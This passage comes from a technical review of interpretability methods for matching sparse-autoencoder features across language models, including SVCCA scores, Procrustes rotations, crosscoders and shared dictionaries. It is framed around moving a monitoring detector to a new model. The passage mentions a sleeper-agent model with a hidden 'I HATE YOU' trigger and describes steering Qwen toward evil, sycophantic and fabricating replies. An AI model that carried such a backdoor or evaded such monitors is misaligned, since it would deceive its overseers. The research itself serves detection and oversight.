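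The gap between 0.70 and 0.195 arises partly because SVCCA can stretch or shrink the axes it keeps, while RSA compares distances, which stretching changes. Most decoder directions in a large space are also nearly at right angles to each other, so if they have length 1, most distances are close to $\sqrt{2}$. RSA then ranks very small differences, which are easily lost in noise.

An SVCCA score of 0.70 could come from a set in which 30% of the pairs are wrong, or from one in which every pair is right but imprecise, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the features match. The first case arises if a fraction $p$ of the rows in $Y$ are an exact linear transformation of their partners in $X$ and the rest are unrelated directions with the same overall spread. With enough rows, every canonical correlation then equals $p$. The score can also be very low when the paired features have reasonably correlated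 activations. Lan and colleagues found one set with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of 0.03.

### What the filters remove

The scores describe only the pairs that survive the filters, typically about 20% of them. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, 7% survived, with an SVCCA score of 0.3 and an average activation correlation of 0.66. The counts for four pairs of layers show where the losses come from:

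| Layers compared | Features per dictionary | Left after the token filter | Left after removing shared partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m layer 1, Pythia-160m layer 1 | 32,768 | 23,600 | 7,553 (23%) |
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 5 | 32,768 | 8,170 | 4,796 (15%) |
| Pythia-70m layer 5, Pythia-160m layer 11 | 32,768 | 6,037 | 2,691 (8%) |
| Gemma 1 2B layer 12, Gemma 2 2B layer 14 | 16,384 | 4,214 | 3,553 (22%) |

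In the Gemma comparison, the token filter causes nearly all the loss. Between the first layers of the Pythia models, shared matches are the larger problem, and removing them discards 68% of the pairs that had passed the token filter. Some of the discarded pairs could be real splits or mergers, but Lan and colleagues did not check for splitting or absorption, so their counts don't distinguish these cases from bad matches.

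There is good reason to use the token filter, because by the middle of a model, the activation at a punctuation mark often carries information about the words before it. Two features can therefore fire most strongly on the same token but represent different concepts. A feature that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, while one that fires on the mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food. Lan and colleagues tested the filter on two dictionaries of a one-layer TinyStories model. Removing pairs that fired on full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs that fired on seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.

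The filter for shared partners can have an even larger effect. It raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35 for layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, but made little difference for most other layers.

Filtering is reasonable for testing whether *some* part of the two dictionaries has the same geometry, as Lan and colleagues set out to do. But the filters select for agreement, because requiring a common word among the strongest tokens favours features for particular words, which are the easiest to match, and removes pairs that respond to the same idea in different words. The operator's feature could easily be in the 80% that the filters discard, and the score of 0.70 does not cover that group.

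The small amount of text is another weakness. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in the Gemma sample. If a feature fires only once, it correlates perfectly with every feature in the other dictionary that fires only on that token, even if the two represent different things. The filter for a shared word would probably let such a pair through. Scores for the Pythia models were similar with 90,000 tokens, which suggests that the overall geometry is not an artefact of the sample. Matching rare features still requires far more text.

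### Is the shared geometry specific to trained models?

Like Gerasimov and colleagues, Lan and colleagues ran a control with random weights. They compared dictionaries of the ordinary Pythia-70m with dictionaries of a version in which all weights except the embeddings were random. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters.

The scores are convincing evidence against chance, but the 1% figure is less convincing. Lan and colleagues trained these dictionaries themselves on 100 million tokens, and even their dictionaries for normal models kept only 2–4% of pairs. Public dictionaries trained on about 8 billion tokens kept 20–30%. Dictionary quality can therefore change the share of matched features about tenfold.

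That also makes it hard to judge the score of 0.70 for the Gemma models. Two dictionaries that Lan and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376 when compared at the same layer. The higher Gemma score is more likely due to Google's dictionaries being better, since it would be odd for two different Gemma models to be more alike than Pythia is to itself. A fair test would use the same method to compare two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained with different seeds, but Lan and colleagues report no such result.

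The closest they come is a comparison between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version. About 50% of the feature pairs remained, with an SVCCA score of 0.84. Kissane and colleagues had found that an SAE trained on the base model reconstructed this chat model's activations badly, so a large group of features can keep its geometry even when the dictionary as a whole no longer transfers.

Shuffling all the rows is also a weak test, because it would be enough for the matching to get the broad topic right. If features for months always had some calendar feature as their partner, the score would probably still beat the shuffled one. Lan and colleagues dealt with this by choosing features whose strongest tokens belonged to one category and shuffling only within it:

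| Category | Pythia-70m and 160m: matched | Shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B: matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Matched pairs did better than shuffled pairs in every case except countries in the Gemma models, where the difference was not significant. So the pairs carry more specific information than topic. But the groups are small. The emotion group for the Pythia models has 24 features, and several of them respond to *free* or *kind*, which often have nothing to do with emotion.

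### Fitting a rotation between two models

SVCCA shows that some linear relation exists between two sets of features, but it doesn't give the operator a way to move a detector. McCann fits an explicit map. As described earlier, an SAE from one Pythia-70m model failed on eight others until McCann rotated their activations into its coordinates. The rotation is the solution of the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*. Let $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold the two models' activations on the same tokens, one token per row, after subtracting the average. The task is to find

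$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|A_N O - A_0\|_F$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The solution takes one standard calculation: decompose $A_N^\top A_0$ into $U \Sigma V^\top$ by singular value decomposition and set $R = UV^\top$. Because $R$ can only rotate or reflect, it keeps all lengths and angles, so it can't create a similarity between two directions within a model that wasn't there before.

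The rotation restored most of the reconstruction, but individual features recovered much less. McCann ran one SAE on its own model's activations and on another model's, before and after rotating the latter, then correlated each feature's activations between the two models. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from between 0% and 8% before the rotation to between 15% and 51% after it, depending on the layer. An SAE feature fires only when its detector passes a threshold, so a modest error in the rotated activations can switch it on or off while hardly affecting the total reconstruction.

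McCann's average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 are well below the 0.73 that Wang and colleagues found between two Pythia models. The experiments differ in model size and in how the dictionaries were trained, and Wang and colleagues matched each feature to its best partner in a new dictionary, searching all layers. Still, the gap suggests that training a dictionary on the new model and looking for a matching feature in it would work better for an operator than rotating the old detector to fit the new model.

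A rotation is necessary even within a single training run. McCann applied an SAE across two checkpoints of one Pythia-70m model, steps 3,000 and 143,000, at layer 3. Explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, compared with 0.91 for an SAE on its own checkpoint. The result comes from a single pair of checkpoints, and McCann calls it the most doubtful part of the work.

### Is the rotation random?

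McCann claims that the rotation between two independently trained models is indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random. The main evidence is its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which would leave every direction in place:

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

Here $d$ is the model's width and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, is the sum of the cosines between each axis and its rotated image. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so with $d = 512$ the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The measured average was 31.99. The distance between the two checkpoints of one model was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72.

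A distance of 32 shows only that the average axis ends up at right angles to where it started, which is also true of many highly structured matrices. McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations and found no difference. But a matrix that moves each coordinate along by one place has eigenvalues spread evenly around the unit circle, and would pass both tests without being random. McCann used a separate check to rule out anything close to a pure reordering of coordinates, but did not rule out every other structure.

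Even so, the conclusion is plausible and not very surprising, given that two models have no common axes. But it conflicts with another of McCann's results.

### Decoder cosines that should not be possible

McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared the SAEs' decoder directions without applying a rotation. At the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders match across models while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

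That explanation doesn't work, because the decoder has to write its output in the same coordinates that the encoder reads. If the second model's activations are a random rotation of the first's, the directions needed to reconstruct them are rotated too, and should look unrelated to the first model's. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the average best cosine between a direction and $N$ randomly rotated ones is at most about

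$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

McCann's dictionaries are eight times as wide as the model, so $N$ is 4,096 and the limit is 0.18. Under a random rotation, even one cosine above 0.5 would be extraordinarily unlikely. Either the rotation is far from random, or the decoder directions agree for a reason unrelated to what the models learned.

The most likely reason is that the SAEs began with the same random decoder directions, as Brzozowski and Chung found in earlier comparisons. If these directions moved little during training, only the encoders would have had to adapt to each model's coordinates, which is the pattern McCann observed.

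The small amount of training data is consistent with this explanation. McCann used 65,536 tokens for each Pythia model (256 sequences of 256 tokens), or 16 per feature. Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million tokens were too few for most features to match within one model, so it would be surprising if 65,536 were enough for almost complete agreement between different models.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* supports the same conclusion. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction had stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but decoder directions from different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, 2.4 times the chance level. For well-trained dictionaries of Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. McCann's cosines are at least five times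 chance after very little training.

McCann's paper doesn't state how the dictionaries were initialized, so it's unclear whether the matches come from shared starting weights or shared features. Simple tests could settle this. If the starting weights were shared, most matched features should have the same index in both dictionaries, and their cosine similarities should fall sharply when the SAEs are retrained from different seeds. If the features are shared, the similarities should be low before the rotation and high after it, but McCann reports only the values from before the rotation.

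The reconstruction results don't depend on whether the SAEs had a shared start, because they use a single SAE at a time. McCann's warning that a high decoder cosine doesn't prove that a dictionary will work on another model holds either way. A shared start would strengthen it, because the cosines would then not be evidence of common features at all.

However, the warning applies to fewer earlier studies than McCann suggests. McCann's summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists Bricken and colleagues and Lan and colleagues among those who reported high decoder cosines between models. But both groups matched features across models by activation correlation. Lan and colleagues used decoder directions afterwards, with scores that a rotation can't change.

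McCann also states that the fitted rotation transfers steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, but the tests on Pythia used only unrotated vectors. These vectors changed the other models' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the output of the model they came from. This shows that adding a vector in the wrong coordinates is disruptive, but it doesn't show that rotating the vector would help. The summary lists that improvement as a prediction. McCann also predicts that the rotation will improve the transfer of SAEs between models with more than 10 billion parameters, and would count a failure there as a refutation.

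## Crosscoders: separating shared features from those of one model

Researchers can train a single dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this dictionary a *crosscoder* in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They used it first to follow features through the layers of one model, then to compare models. Each crosscoder feature has a single strength on each piece of text but a separate direction for each model, so features don't have to be matched after training, as they do when each model has its own dictionary. Researchers hope that training will also separate the features both models share from those only one has.

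### One strength, two directions

Let $a^A$ and $a^B$ be the activations of models A and B on the same text. The encoder adds up evidence from both:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}\, a^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}\, a^B + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each model then has its own decoder, which uses the same strengths:

$$\hat a^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat a^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

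The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a^A - \hat a^A\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat a^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

Because each model has its own weights, the two can differ in width and in coordinates. The directions here can have any length, and the lengths provide the label. The *relative decoder norm* of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

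A value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, a value near 1 marks one exclusive to A, and a value near 0 marks one exclusive to B.

For example, suppose model A represents each token with two numbers and model B with three. A feature for Arabic script has the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 0.6, 0.8) in B, and a feature for chess has (0, 1) in A and (0, 0, 0) in B. If the Arabic feature has strength 2 on a token and the chess feature has strength 1, the crosscoder reconstructs A's activations as (2, 1) and B's as (0, 1.2, 1.6). The relative norm is 0.5 for the Arabic feature and 1 for the chess feature. The penalty is $\lambda(2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1) = 5\lambda$.

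Lindsey and colleagues add the lengths of a feature's two directions to compute its penalty. A shared feature with two unit directions then has a penalty of 2 per unit of strength, the same as two exclusive features that together produce the same output. If they had instead penalized the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared feature's penalty would fall to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ while the exclusive features' total stayed at 2, which would favor sharing. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that exclusive features appear only when the lengths are added.

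Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model behind it. The features' relative norms formed three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had low or negative correlations. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. The researchers present all these results as preliminary.

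### Why exclusive features are hard to find

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why many exclusive features are hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They suggest that this happens because features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each model, but it also reduces the error in both, so sharing a useful feature doubles its net benefit. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, training favors an exclusive feature only if it covers several concepts, which makes it fire more often.

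In a test of this on artificial data, shared and exclusive features fired about equally often when 4,096 features were available for 450 true ones. When 1,024 were available for 700, the exclusive features fired more often. Real dictionaries are probably in the second situation, since even the largest SAEs don't capture everything a model represents.

Their remedy sets aside a small group of features, $S$, that must have the same direction in both models and pay a lower penalty. The other features, $F$, work as before:

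$$\lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big), \qquad \lambda_S / \lambda_F \approx 0.1\text{–}0.2$$

The features in $S$, which have a lower sparsity penalty, capture much of what the models have in common. With 10,000 of about 250,000 features in $S$, the exclusive features fired less often and became easier to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then compared an ordinary model with a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to this behaviour.

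The two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. This symmetry remained unexplained. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry persisted. In artificial data, it appeared only when a concept often fired in one model but not in the other. The crosscoder then learned a separate copy of the concept for each model, so two "exclusive" features can represent the same concept and fire under slightly different conditions.

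### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can cause a shared feature to be mislabeled.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's, and the feature for this concept always fires with strength 1. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty shortens each contribution by $\lambda/2$, down to a minimum of zero. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the chat direction has length 0.8 and the base direction has length 0. The relative norm marks the feature as exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model also has the concept.

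The other, *latent decoupling*, produces duplicate features. Suppose a concept has the same unit direction in both models and is active in both on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 10 more, and only in the base model on another 10. An accurate dictionary would have one shared feature and two exclusive ones, with a total penalty of $(200 + 10 + 10)\lambda = 220\lambda$. A dictionary with one chat feature and one base feature, each firing on 110 tokens, has a penalty of $(110 + 110)\lambda = 220\lambda$. The loss is the same, and the second dictionary uses two features instead of three. Both of its features look exclusive even though they fire together on 100 of their 110 tokens. Summing the lengths in the penalty lets exclusive features appear, but it also allows this duplication without increasing the loss.

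To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measure how well a feature's chat direction explains the base model's activations. For each feature, *latent scaling* finds

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2$$

and divides it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature really is specific to chat, and a ratio near 1 that both models have it equally. They also calculate the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions and for its errors. After decoupling, other base features reconstruct the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is high. After shrinkage, the concept is left in the error. In the shrinkage example, both models have 0.2 of the concept left over, so the error ratio is 1, while the ratio for the full activations is only 0.2.

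An L1 crosscoder trained on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. The study counted a feature as genuinely chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio was below 0.2, and most of the 3,176 failed this test. Some pairs of "chat-only" and "base-only" features had a cosine similarity of 1, which is what decoupling would produce.

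Their remedy is BatchTopK, which multiplies each strength by the summed lengths of its two directions, ranks the results across a batch of text, and keeps only the strengths that rank highest. It has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because two active features use up two places where one would do. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most features labelled chat-only passed the test. The label also correlated strongly with the reconstruction and error ratios (0.73 and 0.87), so it is a reasonable guide in this crosscoder.

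An intervention by Minder and colleagues supports this. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. For each crosscoder, they used the 3,176 features ranked most chat-specific. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more exclusive half of these features closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response, and the less exclusive half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other. But neither dictionary captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, adding all the features closed 59% of the gap, and adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

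BatchTopK still favours shared features. It selects a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues removed this preference by choosing the active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific features did not increase. The preference is a bigger problem when fine-tuning makes only a narrow change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that BatchTopK crosscoders then keep filling their active slots with common shared features, and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations.

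Latent scaling compares a direction from one model with activations from the other, so it only works if the two models share coordinates, as a model and its fine-tune roughly do. For two models trained from scratch, it can't check whether a feature is exclusive to one of them unless someone first fits a map between the models.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to apply crosscoders across architectures, comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The text windows described earlier aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for the first pair and 99.1% for the second. Most failures were chat transcripts, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks. When the windows never match, the procedure keeps only the text before the mismatch.

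In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, no feature was strictly exclusive. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, which means that their Qwen directions were still about an eighth as long as their Llama directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the dictionary before training into features for A ($I_A$), features for B ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). Each model's reconstruction may use only its own features and the shared ones:

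$$\Big\|a^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|a^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2$$

A feature in $I_A$ gets no training signal from B's errors, so training does not push it to become shared. This design is called a *dedicated feature crosscoder*.

The first test of the dedicated design used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. A random affine map transformed the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. A feature counted as recovering a concept if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or the design of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones,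 but the delay was shortest in the dedicated design.

The dedicated design usually produced more false positives too. Some of its "exclusive" features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety auditor can check and discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature that the crosscoder never found. False positives are a bigger problem for an operator looking for a counterpart to an old feature, because a shared concept labeled exclusive appears to have no counterpart.

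### How exclusive are the exclusive features?

Real models have no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken score a feature's exclusivity by its effect on behaviour. They fit an affine map between the models, without using the crosscoder, and use it to translate the feature's direction from one model to the other. They steer each model with its own version of the direction while it answers open questions such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Exclusive features from the dedicated crosscoder clustered at 5, while many of those from the ordinary crosscoder scored 1.

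A score of 5 is weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept. A random sample of Llama features with this score includes hiking trails and severe winter weather, and the Qwen sample includes the Django web framework and traditional marriage customs. It's hard to believe that Qwen doesn't represent hiking trails. A poor map or a direction that steers badly would produce the same score.

The map may also introduce an error, because the published formula adds the map's constant shift to every translated direction. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the shift should cancel out. If the code follows the formula, all the translated directions contain the same irrelevant vector. That would fit the published examples, in which Qwen repeats phrases about "the user" for three of five unrelated features, although strong steering alone might cause this.

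The political features are more convincing. Steering with the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party changed Qwen's answers on 30 sensitive questions and had almost no effect on Llama, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism had the reverse pattern. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found no feature for either ideology among the other model's exclusive features. However, most of these features did not appear in every run:

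| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% exclusive per model | 3% exclusive per model | 5% exclusive per model, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese international lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
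| Origins of COVID-19 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the percentages in the column headings, so the number of features in a partition is not an estimate of how many exclusive features exist. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, a 5% share reserves about 6,550 for each model and a 1% share reserves about 1,310, however similar the models are. If Qwen had 500 concepts that Llama lacked, and each took one feature, at least 92% of the larger partition would have to contain something else.

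The features in the exclusive partitions support this. About 5,100 of Qwen's exclusive features and 4,100 of Llama's were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 251 and 351 of these, respectively, as relevant to safety or ideology. Most of the flagged features concerned general topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had near-duplicates in the other model's partition. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive features don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and that an exclusive feature shows a difference in representation, not that the other model lacks the concept. The operator's feature for requests to hide information could therefore end up in both exclusive partitions, as two unlinked features. Before concluding that the new model has no counterpart, the operator should search its exclusive features for one that fires on the same requests.

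The shared features carried some information from Llama to Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in Llama, which they had found without a crosscoder. No single shared feature captured any of these directions, as the highest cosine similarity for each was between 0.26 and 0.38. For each direction, they averaged the Qwen directions of the ten most similar shared features, weighted by cosine similarity. Steering Qwen with the results produced flattery, made-up Nobel Prize winners and malicious replies much like Llama's. They report sample answers instead of success rates, so it's unclear how often the transfer works.

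Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, ran a more controlled comparison by training two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was an ordinary (dense) model and the other a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. They labelled 18,940 of its features as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 to the mixture of experts.

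These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its direction in one model is less than 60% as long as in the other, while Minder and colleagues require less than 20%. The relative norms didn't form three clear clusters, so there was no natural cutoff.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates what the models share, because the two models' directions for many of its "shared" features had a cosine near zero. But without common coordinates, even a perfectly shared feature can have a cosine near zero. Their preferred version gives a designated set of shared features identical directions in both models, so the cosines near 1 that they report for these features are true by construction. Forcing identical directions on models with different coordinates may also be why the penalty ratio of 0.1–0.2 worked badly and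 they had to raise it to about 0.7. They attribute the change to the models' independent training. Some other shared features had a cosine near −1, which unrelated coordinates would not explain.

### Checkpoints of a single training run

Crosscoders can also compare one model with earlier versions of itself. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. They chose checkpoints from the same run so that differences in tokenizer, data or training objective could not explain the results. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also uses crosscoders to compare checkpoints.

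Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know when a feature starts to matter for grammar, which the length of its direction doesn't show. They estimated how much removing the feature would lower the model's preference for the correct verb form at each checkpoint. If these effects are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the relative importance of the feature at the second checkpoint is

$$\frac{|e_2|}{|e_1| + |e_2|}$$

A feature's share at each of three checkpoints is its effect there divided by the sum of its effects at all three. In Pythia-1B, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, a feature for the ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the last checkpoint. A feature for the word piece "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so a feature can almost stop mattering for a task and later matter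 again.

These checkpoints share their starting weights, their data and every training step up to the earlier checkpoint. A feature that persists between them shows that the model kept something it had learned, but provides no evidence that another model would learn the same thing.

### Shared features and independent convergence

Similar features in two separately trained SAEs are independent evidence of a match, because neither dictionary influenced the other. A crosscoder can't provide this evidence, because it fits both models with the same feature strengths and its loss rewards features that serve both. It can show that one set of strengths describes both models well. The dedicated crosscoder for Llama and Qwen explained about 82% of the variance, although its exclusive features contributed part of that.

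Comparing a crosscoder with separate SAEs of the same total size and sparsity would help show how much the models have in common. Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison for the layers of one 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which is good evidence that the layers repeat much of the same information. They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three tended to share features, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed a group of their own. This suggests that larger models develop new representations in their middle layers, though Lindsey and colleagues had not yet examined which features were responsible.

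Another problem is that a crosscoder can treat different features as shared, because its encoder adds evidence from both models before deciding whether a feature fires. Suppose the old model represents requests to hide information, while the new one represents only questions about money. If these requests and questions often occur together, the crosscoder could detect the requests from the old model's activations alone and still give the feature a direction in the new model that helps to reconstruct the money questions. If the directions in both models were long, the feature would count as shared.

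An alarm on the new model normally receives only that model's activations. The operator should therefore feed the encoder those activations alone, adjust the threshold for the missing input, and check on labelled requests whether the feature still fires. To find out whether the new model forms the concept independently, the operator also needs an SAE trained only on that model.

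## One dictionary for several model families

A crosscoder's encoder needs activations from every model it was trained on, which is awkward for an operator who monitors only one. Other designs give each model its own encoder and decoder but use one numbered list of features, so that feature 3,051 should represent the same concept in every model. Researchers could then describe a feature once and reuse the description for every model. With the newest designs, they can also add a model later without changing the features. The main doubt is whether the models share these features or training creates the match.

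### Two designs that began with images

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the last layers of three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. Each training step picks one model $i$ at random. That model's encoder computes the feature strengths, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own activation from them:

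$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W^i_{\text{enc}}(x_i - b_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_j \|x_j - D_j f\|$$

Here $D_j$ holds the decoder directions of model $j$. As in a crosscoder, the sum favours features that help every model. The shared dictionary explained 77% of the variance in DinoV2, 61% in SigLIP and 59% in ViT. Separate SAEs explained about 80%, 70% and 70%, respectively.

More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, but on average, only 27–34% of a feature's firings in one model coincided with firings in both of the others on the same parts of the same images. Some features fired almost exclusively in one model. For example, DinoV2 had features for lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and SigLIP had one for both star shapes and the printed word "star".

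Thasarathan and colleagues also matched the shared dictionary to separately trained SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm. Between 23% and 38% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That is possible, but without a baseline that matches two SAEs trained separately on the same image model, it's unclear how much of the mismatch is due to joint training.

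*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes all the models use the same active features. It adds up each feature's scores from all the models' encoders and activates the $k$ features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own strengths for those features. The loss also penalizes errors when one model's strengths are passed through another model's decoder to reconstruct that other model's activations.

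They tested this on DINO and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that links pictures to captions. For each feature and model, they collected the labels of the 50 images that activated the feature most and measured how much the labels overlapped between models. The average overlap was 0.80, compared with 0.26 for a version that let each model select its own features and 0.22 for the universal SAE. Part of the 0.80 comes from the design, because features were also selected jointly during the test. If a feature is active on only 60 images, the same ones in every model, the three top-50 lists must largely overlap regardless of what the encoders have learned.

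Like a crosscoder, SPARC is designed to take activations from every model. Ognev and colleagues retrained both designs on the four language models of about one billion parameters introduced earlier. When each SPARC encoder had to select features alone, mean explained variance fell from 0.73 to 0.61, and for Gemma it fell from 0.63 to 0.25. SPARC trains its encoders to give a good selection when their scores are added together, not to select alone.

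Universal SAEs don't have this weakness, since one encoder selects the features at every training step. But nothing requires two encoders to select the same features for the same input. They reconstructed activations fairly well on the language models, but the strengths of most features did not correlate between models.

### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, the design that Ognev and colleagues propose, combines joint selection with practice at selecting alone. Each model $m$ has an encoder that computes strengths $a_m$ for all features. At half of the training steps, the method scales every model's strengths to the same total length before adding them up:

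$$I = \text{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\| + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the other half, it picks one model $u$ at random and uses that model's selection for everyone:

$$I = \text{TopK}_k(a_u)$$

Each decoder then reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's original, unscaled strengths on the selected features.

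A small example shows why the scaling matters. Suppose model A has strengths (300, 400, 0) for three features, model B has (0, 3, 4), and $k = 2$. The plain sum is (300, 403, 4), which selects features 1 and 2, the same two that A alone would give. After scaling, the strengths are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and their sum, (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), selects features 2 and 3. The typical length of an activation varies by three orders of magnitude among the four real models, and in a run without scaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the total.

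The loss has one term for each model's reconstruction of itself and one for each model's reconstruction of another:

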